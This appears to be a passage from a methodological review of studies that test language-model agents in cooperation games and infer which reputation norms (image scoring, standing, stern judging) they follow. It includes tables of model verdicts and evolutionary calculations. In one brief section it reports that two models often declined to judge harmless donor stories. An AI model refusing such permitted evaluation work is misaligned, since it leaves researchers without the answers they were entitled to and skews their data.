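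In the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation pays each player more than any alternative, agents had little temptation to defect. They earned 4.96 of 5 possible points with the simpler record, 4.89 with the fuller one, and 3.67 without a record. This suggests that the models could understand the records, but the evidence is weak because an agent can cooperate in that game without reading anyone's history.

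The comparison with people is also doubtful. Bolton and colleagues found that students responded more strongly to a recipient's last act when its context appeared next to it, but nobody knows how those students would have coped with 14 lines of nested histories.

### Does a longer history do harm?

Tewolde and colleagues also report more cooperation when agents saw fewer rounds, and suggest that models handle long histories badly. In their data, cooperation was higher with two rounds than with three, but no lower with four than with three. The main experiment lies in the middle of both ranges, yet it had the lowest cooperation rate of all five settings under repeated play and with the fuller record. If length had a steady effect, the lowest rate would be at one end of the range. Something else about the main experiment, or chance, probably lowered its rate.

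The weighting of the rounds makes an effect of history length even less plausible. The experiment ran for 15 rounds, and the rates give later rounds less weight, to match the chance that the game would last that long. The first three rounds therefore make up half of the total. In those rounds, agents allowed to see two past rounds and agents allowed to see three read the same history, because no more than two rounds have happened. For the fuller record to lower the overall rate from 54% to 36%, it would have to lower the rate in the remaining rounds by about 37 percentage points, which is a lot for one extra round of history.

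A longer record could reduce cooperation even if it doesn't confuse the model. Agents in this experiment choose a probability of cooperating, the program draws an action from it, and other agents see only that action. An agent that always chooses 90% has an 81% chance of a clean record over two rounds, 73% over three and 66% over four. Partners who insist on a clean record will therefore refuse it more often when they can see more rounds.

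With the simpler record, a lower chance of continuing also seemed to increase cooperation, from 32% at a 90% chance to 54% at a 70% chance. Theory predicts the opposite. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 point by defecting and then loses 1 point in each round that others punish it. If they punish it for the three rounds in which the defection is visible, its expected loss is 1.5 points when the chance of continuing is 70% and 2.4 points when it is 90%, so defecting should be less attractive at 90%.

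But the weighting may explain this result too. The first round counts for about 30% of the total when the chance of continuing is 70%, and for only 10% to 13% when it is 90%. If agents start by cooperating and then stop, the reported cooperation rate will be higher in the shorter game even if they behave the same in both.

### Why a good record helped less than no record

Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they were less likely to cooperate with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

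The comparison between partners with good records and partners without a history is misleading, because the latter appear only in the first round. By the time an agent sees a good record, it has played at least once and may have met a defector. A partner that cooperated last round may also have defected in one of the two rounds before that. To test whether a good record makes agents less cooperative, a researcher would have to introduce newcomers during the game and compare how agents treat them with how they treat partners with clean records in the same round.

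Tewolde and colleagues suggest two reasons why cooperation might decline. Free riding may seem easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and a few uncooperative players may spoil everyone's encounters, since all the others have to judge each dispute correctly. The payoffs fit the second reason. The models played in mixed populations. In the public goods game with the fuller record, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning earned 0.947 points a round, less than the 1 point it would have earned if all players had kept their points, so it must have contributed more than it got back. Qwen3-30B earned 1.151. The record did not protect the contributors, perhaps partly because a player in a group of three cannot withhold help from one member without also hurting the other.

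In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, the two games with the least cooperation, every model except the two Geminis defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round. There was no record to read yet, so no format could have prevented those defections.

Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that agents gave for their choices. Uncertainty about other players appeared in 58% of the explanations under the reputation mechanism, and reciprocity did not appear. The classification depends on the judgement of a model that was also one of the players, and the agents' stated reasons may not have determined their choices. Tewolde and colleagues also found that cooperation rises when better-performing models replace worse ones, but this finding does not cover the reputation mechanism because they could not run that analysis with constantly changing partners.

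### Replacing written comments with ones and zeros

Zhu and colleagues compared two formats in ALIGN, their system in which agents publish comments about one another. Normally, an agent that has seen a donor's choice writes a message in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism. In the other format, it could only publish a 1 or a 0. Without an agreed meaning for the two digits, cooperation dropped sharply. When the prompt stated that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models still cooperated less than they had with written comments.

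The first result mostly shows that a signal needs an agreed meaning. If half the agents used 1 for help and the other half used it for refusal, a donor would learn nothing from seeing a 1. The second result is more interesting because, in theory, truthful reports of each act are enough to sustain cooperation in this game. Zhu and colleagues conclude that written comments provide context about norms that a digit cannot.

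That may be so, but the comments also differ from the digits in other ways. Even with the stated meaning, a 0 could stand for a refusal or for the witness's opinion of the donor, and a donor cannot tell whether a refusal was justified. A comment can report the act, its context and a verdict with five grades instead of two. It is also longer, and it may remind the reader that cooperation benefits everyone. It would be useful to add a condition that uses a plain sentence with no verdict, such as "Mira refused Petra". If that worked as well as the full comments, it would suggest that the models needed the facts and not the evaluation.

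### What else changes with the format

Jung and colleagues showed agents a score together with the choices behind it, so an agent that cooperates with high scorers may be responding to the score, the choices or both. A researcher can separate these influences by using accurate histories in which the score and the recent choices conflict. For example, one recipient has a score of +3 after nine decisions but refused in the last three, and another has a score of −3 after nine decisions but helped in the last three. An agent that helps the first and refuses the second is following the score, while one that does the reverse is following the recent choices.

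The order of the acts can matter too. The chain in Vallinder and Hughes's prompt and the records in *CoopEval* both start with the most recent round, so an agent that gives more weight to whatever it reads first would appear to give more weight to recent behaviour. To tell these apart, researchers should show half the agents the oldest act first.

The recipient's wealth can also reveal its past. Vallinder and Hughes told donors how many units the recipient had. Consider a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 in which everyone starts with 10 units and has been a donor once and a recipient once:

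| | Received help | Received no help |
|---|---|---|
| **Helped** | 14 | 9 |
| **Refused** | 15 | 10 |

A donor can tell from the exact balance whether the recipient helped. A condition meant to provide no information about reputation should therefore leave out the balance as well.

### Separating content from format

A small experiment can vary the content of a record independently of its presentation. The content has four versions. The recipient either helped or refused, and the person it helped or refused had themselves either helped or refused somebody before. Each version appears as separate lines or as prose, and in neutral or evaluative words. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions. For a recipient who refused a refuser, the four presentations might be:

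| | Neutral words | Evaluative words |
|---|---|---|
| **Lines** | Round 3: Mira refused Petra. Round 2: Petra refused Oskar. | Round 3: Mira let Petra down. Round 2: Petra let Oskar down. |
| **Prose** | In round 3 Petra asked Mira for help, and Mira refused. Petra had refused Oskar the round before. | In round 3 Petra asked Mira for help, and Mira let her down. Petra had let Oskar down the round before. |

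The evaluative word depends only on the act, so it never shows whether a refusal was justified. The researcher keeps all the texts about equally long, randomizes the order of the two acts and leaves out scores and balances.

For each presentation, the researcher then calculates how much more often the agent helps someone who refused a refuser than someone who refused a helper. If this difference is about the same in all four presentations, the agent is responding to the content. If it appears only in prose, or only with evaluative words, a result from one presentation would not carry over to the others. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* follows the same principle when it compares tables with narratives.

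With 100 different prompts in each condition, the experiment needs 1,600 decisions. If agents help about half the time, that gives an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 10 percentage points between justified and unjustified refusals. The same 1,600 decisions can reliably detect an effect of format on this difference only if the difference changes by about 20 points between lines and prose. Detecting a 10-point change would take 6,400 decisions.

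## Inferring which norm an agent follows

Developers do not normally write an assessment norm into a language model, so researchers have to infer which norm, if any, describes what the model does. They can describe a donor's choice and ask the agent whether that donor is now good or bad. They can also make the agent the donor, show it recipients with carefully chosen records, and observe whom it helps. Asking for a verdict gives more direct evidence of the norm, but the agent gives up no payoff by answering. Donating does reduce its payoff, though researchers must then infer the judgement behind the choice.

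### Asking for a verdict

Pires and colleagues gave each of their 21 models 43,200 short stories. In every story, the model already has a good or bad opinion of someone who needs help, and a second person either helps or does not. The model must then judge the second person, answering only "good" or "bad".

Combining five wordings, nine situations (eight kinds of request and one that mentions no request) and 240 ordered pairs drawn from 16 names gives 10,800 stories. Each appears four times, once for each combination of a good or bad recipient with a helpful or unhelpful donor. These combinations are the four columns of the norm table, so averaging the answers in each gives four numbers between 0 and 1 to compare with the 0s and 1s of the theoretical norms.

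Theorists already allow for such in-between values. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025), for instance, defines an assessment rule as a function that returns the probability of a "good" verdict. But Pires and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, so a value of 0.53 in their results means that the model approved in about 53% of the stories and would probably approve in the same ones if asked again, not that it had a 53% chance of approving in each story.

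### What the 21 models answered

The table gives a selection of the models, with the share of good verdicts in percent.

| Model | Helped a good recipient | Refused a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 0 | 96 | 14 | Image scoring |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 3 | 100 | 31 | Image scoring |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | 14 | 100 | 30 | Image scoring |
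| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 100 | 69 | Simple standing |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 15 | 100 | 62 | Simple standing |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100 | 3 | 84 | 68 | Simple standing |
| Grok 2 | 100 | 0 | 72 | 51 | No clear norm |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96 | 0 | 46 | 1 | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 2 | 27 | 83 | Stern judging |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 85 | 100 | 84 | Calls nearly everyone good |

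The models agree about how to treat good recipients but differ about bad ones. Nineteen of the 21 always approved of helping a good recipient, and only Llama 2 7B usually approved of refusing one. Fifteen approved of helping a bad recipient at least 95% of the time, but approval of refusing one ranged from 1% to 84% across all 21. Only Llama 3.3 70B usually disapproved of helping a bad recipient and approved of refusing one.

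Pires and colleagues report that most model families move from image scoring towards simple standing as versions and sizes increase. Part of that shift is leniency, since GPT-4o also excuses a fifth of refusals to help a good recipient. A fairer measure subtracts approval of refusing a good recipient from approval of refusing a bad one. By that measure, OpenAI's models still rise from 28 points to 49, Anthropic's from 13 to 48 and DeepSeek's from 16 to 66. Google's Gemini models fall from 67 to 48, and its Gemma models fall from 46 to 1 as they get larger.

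It is harder to tell whether age or size matters. Mistral Small is newer than the other Mistral model and closer to image scoring. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have the same number of parameters, but R1 reasons at length before it answers, which alone could explain the gap between them.

### What the averages hide

Changing only the names in a story shifted the average verdict by almost 10% at most. Models were more forgiving when a woman refused a man than when a man refused a woman. Differences between regions grew when the donor and recipient had names from different parts of the world.

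The situation mattered much more. Models were almost 40% less likely to excuse someone for refusing to help a bad recipient when the story named a concrete need, such as money for food, and spelled out the costs and benefits than when somebody vaguely asked for help. So a model that looks like a blend of two norms may be consistently applying simple standing to small favours and image scoring to serious ones.

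Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge, usually when the donor had refused to help or when the story did not state the costs. Pires and colleagues counted these replies as invalid and left them out of the averages, which therefore cover only stories the model was willing to judge. The missing answers come mostly from cases where the donor refused to help, and these are the cases that distinguish the norms.

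People may consider it neither good nor bad to refuse help to a bad recipient. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked people to rate the same four cases on a scale from 3 to 15. In all three of their scenarios, the median score for refusing a bad recipient was 9, the midpoint. The scores also clustered around the middle, whereas a mixture of image scorers and standing players would have produced two peaks. If participants could have answered only "good" or "bad", the same opinions would have looked like a split between two norms.

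Language models often give a neutral answer when they have the option. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral. A judging test should therefore offer "no change in my opinion" as a third answer and count how often the agent picks it. Under the Staying norm, "no change" is the correct judgment of anyone who has dealt with a bad recipient.

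### Adding one sentence to the prompt

Pires and colleagues also tested whether an extra instruction could change a model's norm. They wrote four:

- **Universalisation:** consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged as you do.
- **Empathising:** consider what you would have done in the donor's place.
- **Signalling:** consider whether your opinion clearly rewards cooperation and discourages its absence.
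- **Motivation:** consider that your opinion can affect whether others help, and that the goal is to maximize cooperation.

Each entry below gives the percentage of good verdicts for helping a bad recipient, then for refusing one.

| Instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 / 70 | 100 / 53 | 61 / 1 | 100 / 21 |
| Universalisation | 47 / 43 | 100 / 47 | 1 / 0 | 100 / 15 |
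| Empathising | 61 / 68 | 100 / 84 | 31 / 0 | 100 / 14 |
| Signalling | 64 / 30 | 100 / 37 | 32 / 0 | 100 / 15 |
| Motivation | 87 / 44 | 100 / 48 | 83 / 0 | 100 / 15 |

Signalling and motivation were the only instructions that each affected most models in much the same way. Signalling made them judge refusals more harshly, unsurprisingly, because the instruction nearly states the image scoring norm. Motivation moved all four models towards image scoring, although that norm sustains less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging when reputations are public. The models seem to have interpreted "maximize cooperation" as an instruction to approve of cooperation.

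Instructions to empathise made Phi-4 much more forgiving and Llama 3.1 8B harsher. When instructed to universalise, Llama 3.1 8B approved of almost nobody, and its approval of helping a good recipient fell from 85% to 2%. Qwen2.5 7B barely changed under any instruction. The test therefore measures the norm of a model together with its prompt, and for some models that norm depends heavily on the prompt.

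### Newer models

The 21 models date from 2023 to early 2025. Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar question, using their game in which three players contribute to a common pool. They varied the player's own reputation, the number of partners in good standing (none, one or two) and the act, and ran each of the 12 resulting cases 50 times.

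With a basic prompt, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back in almost every case, much as image scoring would. This may reverse the drift towards simple standing, but the two tests differ too much to be sure. Holding back in a group also hurts any good partner, which could explain some of the disapproval, but the models still tended to disapprove when both partners were bad. Wei and colleagues gave the acts neutral names, X and Y, but described X as voluntarily shouldering a personal burden to enable a shared outcome, which makes it sound admirable. They also asked whether the act was acceptable, not whether the person was good. Their 50 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 give little more information than a single answer, whereas Pires and colleagues had 10,800 different stories per case.

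Wei and colleagues then added background to the prompt. One version summarized what the leading eight have in common. Another stated that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that withholding help from players in bad standing could be acceptable. Both made the models more likely to approve of holding back, mainly when both partners were bad. With exactly one bad partner, the case where their theory requires a good player to hold back, the models approved of holding back in only a minority of runs. The summary gives little guidance in that case because under it, players earn approval by helping the good and by refusing the bad, and a player with one partner of each kind cannot do both.

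This experiment and the motivation instruction of Pires and colleagues both include the goal of sustaining cooperation, but it moved the models in opposite directions. The most likely reason is the added remark that withholding can be acceptable. If so, the models were following a hint about the answer, and the result is weak evidence of what they would infer from the goal alone.

### Watching whom the agent helps

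To infer a norm from donations, the researcher needs someone who is bad under all four norms. Suppose that nobody at the fair has a record yet. Oskar helps another trader, so he is good under every norm. Petra then refuses Oskar, so she is bad under every norm. Mira then helps Petra, and Jun refuses her. The agent reads this history and decides, in separate conversations, whether to help Mira and whether to help Jun.

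The table shows whom each kind of agent would help. Two more recipients serve as controls, one who helped Oskar and one who refused him:

| Agent | Helped Oskar | Refused Oskar | Mira, who helped Petra | Jun, who refused Petra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Helps | Refuses | Helps | Refuses |
| Simple standing | Helps | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| Stern judging | Helps | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |
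| Shunning | Helps | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Always helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Never helps | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Without the controls, an unconditional helper would look like a follower of simple standing, and an agent that never helps would look like a shunner. The researcher should also make the choice anonymous, so that the agent cannot improve its reputation by helping.

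### Counting the misses

Suppose the agent meets Mira in 20 differently worded prompts and Jun in another 20, and helps Mira 19 times and Jun twice. The estimated helping rates are 95% and 10%. These rates are clearly closest to image scoring, and comparing the likelihood of the data under each norm measures how much better image scoring fits.

The likelihood of a norm is the probability of the observed decisions if the agent follows that norm. Assume that the agent departs from its norm by mistake in 5% of decisions. Each decision that fits the norm then has probability 0.95 and each miss has probability 0.05, so with k misses in 40 decisions

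L = 0.95^(40 − k) × 0.05^k.

| Norm | Misses with Mira | Misses with Jun | Total | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Simple standing | 1 | 18 | 19 | 6.5 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Shunning | 19 | 2 | 21 | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Stern judging | 19 | 18 | 37 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |

Only the ratios between the norms' likelihoods matter. Each additional miss divides a norm's likelihood by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and image scoring has 16 fewer misses than its nearest rival. A researcher who initially considered the four norms equally likely would now be practically certain that the agent follows image scoring. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) uses the same updating from equal odds for a player who watches others and works out which of three strategies they use. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) applies maximum likelihood to language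 models, scoring how well each classic strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma accounts for a model's play.

The 5% error rate should be estimated from the two control recipients, because all four norms agree on whether to help them. If the agent helps 57 of 60 people who helped Oskar and 3 of 60 who refused him, 5% is a reasonable estimate. The calculation also assumes that the 40 decisions are independent, which is why the prompts are worded differently.

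### A mixed result

Suppose the agent helps Mira 19 times out of 20, as before, and Jun 11 times out of 20. Simple standing has 10 misses, image scoring 12, stern judging 28 and shunning 30. Simple standing is therefore 19² = 361 times as likely as image scoring, but this ratio may not be conclusive.

But simple standing fits badly. At a 5% error rate it should produce about 2 misses in 40 decisions, not 10, and 10 or more would happen by chance about once in 50,000 experiments. The calculation only picked the best of four candidates that all fit poorly. The data would be nearly a million times as likely if the agent simply helped Mira 95% of the time and Jun 55% of the time. Those two rates were fitted to the same data, which explains some of that advantage but not a factor that large.

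Raising the assumed error rate would hide the problem. At 20%, simple standing should miss 8 times out of 40, so 10 misses look normal, and the norm's advantage over image scoring shrinks from 361 to 16. But nine of the 10 misses concern Jun, and a general tendency to make mistakes would affect Mira as well. The researcher should set the error rate from the controls and check the fit for each recipient separately.

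Helping Jun 55% of the time can mean different things. Suppose the 20 decisions about him came from four stories, with five runs of each:

| What Jun asks for | Agent A helps | Agent B helps |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a problem | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Advice | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Money | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Money to eat | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Agent A excuses Jun's refusal when Jun needs a small favour but not when he needs money. Agent B is inconsistent in every situation. To predict what an agent will do in a new setting, researchers need to know which kind it is, and they can't learn that from the overall rate of 55%.

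Some agents follow no norm. One that helps Mira and Jun 10 times each out of 20 has 20 misses under every norm, so the four likelihoods are equal. Starting from equal odds, the researcher would end with 25% for each, which looks like uncertainty about the norm when the agent is ignoring the records. The researcher can avoid this by including a candidate that helps everybody at the same rate, which here is more than a hundred trillion times as likely as any of the norms. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, too, a model's play may not consistently match one strategy. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a model whose play matched three different strategies in 26%, 24% and 20% of cases. The mix of strategies also changed with the language of the prompt, and always defecting was most common in Arabic for every model tested. A norm inferred from English prompts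 may therefore not hold in another language.

### Adding the recipient's earlier reputation

Mira and Jun had good reputations before they met Petra. Both keep them under four of the leading eight norms, and only Jun does under the other four. To tell the norms within each group apart, the researcher needs two more donors who already had bad reputations when they met Petra. Suppose Ines and Tomas both refused to help Oskar, and later Ines helped Petra while Tomas refused to.

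| | Approves of Ines only | Approves of both | Approves of Tomas only | Approves of neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approves of Mira and Jun** | L1, standing | L3, simple standing | L4 | L7, staying |
| **Approves of Jun only** | L2, consistent standing | L5 | L6, stern judging | L8, judging |

An agent's decisions toward these four recipients are enough to identify which of the eight norms it follows. A complete test also needs the controls, which bring the total to eight kinds of recipient. There are eight because the recipient's earlier reputation, its act and the reputation of the person it dealt with can each take two values. With 20 decisions for each kind, the test takes 160 in total.

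The agent's own reputation can also affect whether it helps. Under the standing norm, for example, a donor with a bad reputation should help bad recipients. Testing all eight recipients with both a good and a bad reputation for the agent takes 16 cells and 320 decisions. If the agent's own reputation does not affect how it judges others, ten cells and 200 decisions are enough. The researcher can run the eight cells with an agent that has a good reputation, then give it a bad one and show it one clearly good and one clearly bad recipient.

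Neutral reputations increase the number of scenes to judge. In *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) asked people to judge donors in 18 scenes, where donor and recipient could each be good, neutral or bad and the donor either helped or refused. Helping raised a donor's reputation by one step and refusing lowered it by one, except that refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged. This pattern may also explain the middling scores in the 2020 experiments, where the donors had no earlier reputation and so began as neutral.

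### When verdicts and donations disagree

An agent can call Jun good and still not help him. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for values in general. They gave ten language models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, then had them choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts. The correlation between the values a model claimed and those its choices expressed was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites two earlier comparisons that also found substantial divergence. These studies concern broad values and hypothetical choices, so they make a gap between verdicts and donations plausible but don't show how large it is.

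The form of the question can cause part of such a gap. In the experiment by Mahajan and colleagues, one model's stated values correlated at about 0.2 with its choices in dilemmas when it had to pick a side in both. When it could answer neutrally about its values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could be neutral in both, the correlation fell to nearly zero or below for many of them, because few clear choices remained to compare. A donation game resembles the second setup, because a donor has to help or refuse but a judge can reasonably withhold an opinion. Researchers should therefore give only the judge a neutral option.

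Telling an agent its own stated priorities does not reliably make its choices match them. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the values into its instructions, many models' choices matched the ranking less well than before.

A verdict and a donation may also disagree simply because an agent can think well of someone without being willing to help them. Theorists therefore separate the assessment norm, which determines how an agent judges others, from the action rule, which determines whether it helps them. An agent that calls Jun good in 80% of prompts and helps him in 30% may just find the help too costly. To check, the researcher can require the agent to grant one favour, either to Jun or to a trader who refused Oskar. The cost is the same either way, so a preference for Jun reflects a judgement about him. Researchers should collect verdicts and donations in separate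 conversations, because an agent that has just praised Jun may help him only to be consistent.

### When the prompt supplies the reputation

In their stories, Pires and colleagues tell the model that it already considers the recipient bad. This fairly tests how the model uses a reputation, but not how it forms one. In the reputation games of Tewolde and colleagues, agents see past interactions and must work out for themselves who behaved badly.

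Researchers can run the test once with Petra labelled bad and once with only her refusal of Oskar listed. If an agent helps Jun 90% of the time in the first version and 40% in the second, it accepts the excuse but often fails to see that it applies. The labelled version alone would not show this failure. Neither version should label Mira or Jun, because the test is meant to find out what reputations the agent gives them.

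The word "bad" is also ambiguous. Pires and colleagues described the recipient as "a bad person" in one of their five wordings, which could mean somebody violent or dishonest. A model may then approve of helping a bad person who has nothing to eat, but that answer is weak evidence of how it would treat somebody who once refused a favour. In the last of the 2020 scenarios, Yamamoto and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by describing the bad recipient as a player who had chosen not to donate in all five earlier turns.

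### When two norms fit equally well

Some norms predict the same decisions in every test. If an agent privately calls helpers "red" and refusers "blue" and helps the red ones, swapping the two words throughout doesn't change its behaviour. *We both think you did wrong* (2023) starts from 324 strategies, each with a mirror image that cooperates in the same way, and is left with 171 that behave differently. Wei and colleagues drop mirror images from their results for the same reason. This ambiguity is harmless when a researcher infers a norm from donations, because whichever label gets an agent help can count as "good". It matters when the researcher asks the agent for its verdicts, because the answer depends on what the agent means by the words.

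Other ties come from the choice of recipients, as with the four norms that all approve of both Mira and Jun. More decisions about the same recipients cannot break such a tie, because they are equally likely under each of the tied norms. The researcher can either add a recipient about whom the tied norms disagree or report all the norms that fit.

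## Predicting how much cooperation a measured norm will sustain

An agent's verdicts alone don't show whether a population that judged the same way would keep cooperating. To find out, Pires and colleagues put the verdicts of their 21 language models into an evolutionary model, which calculates how strategies spread when players copy those who earn more. They were thinking of people who ask a language model to judge others, but the calculation applies equally to agents that all judge by one norm.

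### From a norm to a cooperation rate

Suppose a population of 100 players has 60 discriminators, 20 players who always help and 20 who never help. Everybody sees every meeting and judges the donor by the same norm, stern judging, and everyone shares one opinion of each player.

Reputations change much faster than strategies in this model, so the calculation begins by finding where they settle while the strategies stay fixed. Let r be the share of players with a good reputation. Under stern judging, a player who always helps becomes good if the recipient is good, which has probability r. A player who never helps becomes good if the recipient is bad, which has probability 1 − r. A discriminator always becomes good. Without mistakes,

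r = 0.6 + 0.2r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.8.

The reputations then determine the payoffs. With b = 5 and c = 1, a player who never helps receives help from the 20 who always help and from the 60 discriminators in the 20% of cases when its reputation is good. It earns 5 × (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 1.6. A player who always helps earns 5 × (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) − 1 = 2.4. A discriminator earns 5 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 3.2. The last term is 0.8 rather than 1 because a discriminator helps only when the recipient is good.

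Next, a random player compares its payoff with another player's and copies that player's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the other player's payoff minus its own. A player who always helps would copy a discriminator 69% of the time here, and the reverse would happen 31% of the time. In one step out of a hundred, the player picks a strategy at random instead, so no strategy disappears for good.

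There are 5,151 ways to divide 100 players among three strategies. Pires and colleagues use the copying rule to calculate the share of time the population spends in each division. The cooperation index is the average cooperation rate across all divisions, weighted by those shares. An index of 0.5 can therefore describe a population that helps half the time, or one that alternates between long periods of near-universal help and near-universal refusal.

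### Four norms with shared reputations

Pires and colleagues assumed that one in a hundred intended favours fails and one in a hundred verdicts is wrong. With these error rates, the same mixture of 60, 20 and 20 players gives the payoffs below. The last column is the long-run index that Pires and colleagues report for each norm at b/c = 5.

| Norm | Discriminators earn | Those who always help earn | Those who never help earn | Cooperation index |
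|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 3.13 | 2.31 | 1.64 | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | 3.09 | 2.92 | 1.54 | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | 1.94 | 2.91 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Shunning | 1.10 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 0.24 |

Discriminators earn the most under both stern judging and simple standing, but their lead over players who always help is 0.82 under stern judging and only 0.18 under simple standing. Unconditional helpers can therefore spread more easily under simple standing and allow defectors to invade. Under image scoring, the unconditional helpers earn the most from the start. Shunning gives nearly everybody a bad reputation, so discriminators help almost nobody and earn little more than players who never help.

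Most of the language models lie between image scoring and simple standing, where the index runs from about 0.5 to 0.75. Only Llama 3.3 70B comes close to the maximum. GPT-4o appears to follow simple standing, but it sustains little cooperation because it excuses a fifth of refusals to help good recipients. With GPT-4o's verdicts in the mixture above, players who never help earn 1.87, and discriminators earn 2.94, barely more than the 2.92 earned by players who always help. Grok 2 follows none of the four norms but still sustains a lot of cooperation. A norm's measured values can therefore matter more than which named norm it most resembles.

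### When observers disagree

When Pires and colleagues let players hold private opinions, the models' ranking reversed. Llama 3.3 70B, which had sustained the most cooperation under shared reputations, sustained almost none. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose norm is close to image scoring, kept a moderate level.

An example with three traders shows why. Petra, Oskar and Jun each have an opinion of the other two. All six opinions are good except Jun's opinion of Petra, which is bad because Jun misread something. From then on, nobody makes a mistake, everybody sees every meeting, and each trader helps those it considers good.

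| Meeting | Stern judging | Bad opinions | Image scoring | Bad opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Jun thinks badly of Petra | 1 | Jun thinks badly of Petra | 1 |
| Oskar meets Petra | He helps, and Jun thinks badly of him for helping someone bad | 2 | He helps, and Jun thinks well of him | 1 |
| Jun meets Oskar | He refuses, and the other two think badly of him | 4 | He helps, and the other two think well of him | 1 |
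| Petra meets Oskar | She helps, and Jun still thinks badly of her | 4 | She helps, and Jun thinks well of her again | 0 |

Under stern judging the split is now permanent. When Petra and Oskar help each other, Jun sees them helping someone bad, and when they refuse him, he sees them refusing someone good, so he keeps judging them both bad. Under image scoring, Jun's opinion of the recipient doesn't affect his verdict, so his mistake lasts only until he next sees Petra help. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) notes more generally that reputations under image scoring develop in the same way whether opinions are public or private. Bad reputations can still spread under image scoring. If Jun had met Petra first, he would have refused her and become bad himself, but Petra and Oskar would have agreed about him.

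The table shows an unlucky order of meetings. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) prove that a group of N players using stern judging recovers from one such disagreement with probability 1 − 1/N if no further mistakes occur. That is two chances in three for the traders and 98% for a group of 50, but the larger group needs 175 donor decisions on average to recover. In their simulations, about two players misread each decision, so new disagreements arise long before the old ones disappear.

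### Why independent opinions undo discrimination

A calculation for large populations gives the same picture. Suppose that everyone is a discriminator, that a share h of all opinions are good, and that any two people's opinions of the same player are independent. Under stern judging, an observer approves of a donor if the two of them agree about the recipient, because the donor then did what the observer would have done. Without mistakes,

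h = h² + (1 − h)².

The share of good opinions, h, stays constant at h = 1 and at h = 1/2, but only the second is stable. If a small share of opinions are bad, that share roughly doubles each time everyone is judged again. Once half of all opinions are bad, judgments are no better than chance, and players who never help have the same reputation as everyone else. Because they also avoid the payoff loss from helping, they earn 2.48 in the mixture of 60, 20 and 20 players, compared with 1.98 for discriminators.

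Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, prove that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. Suppose Petra is deciding whether to help Oskar while Jun watches. Jun's verdict on her affects how much help she later receives, and it may depend on Jun's opinion of Oskar, which she can't infer from her own. She therefore gains nothing by treating recipients she considers good and bad differently. If helping brings her more in future help than the c she gives up, she should help everyone, and otherwise nobody.

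Their equations give the figures below for a population of discriminators where 1% of verdicts are wrong. The last column shows the future help a donor gets from one favour when b = 5 and the favour costs 1.

| Norm | Good opinions, if shared | Good opinions, if independent | Return on a favour, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% | 4.9 |
| Simple standing | 99% | 91% | 4.5 |
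| Stern judging | 99% | 50% | 0 |
| Shunning | 50% | 1% | 0.05 |

Under image scoring and simple standing, a donor does best by helping everyone, so players who never help can invade. Under the other two norms, a donor does best by refusing everyone. The proof covers only populations with at most two strategies, so a mixture of three or more could still cooperate.

Opinions are seldom fully independent or fully shared. Murase and Hilbe measure agreement by the probability that one person thinks well of a player, given that another person does. This probability equals h if opinions are independent and 1 if they are fully shared. Cooperation becomes easier to sustain as the probability rises.

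### How the leading eight fare with private information

Hilbe and colleagues examined a case between the two extremes. Their simulations had 50 players, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing a decision and, if they saw it, a 5% chance of misreading it. Each of the leading eight norms competed with players who always help and players who never help. The table shows how much of the time each norm was in use.

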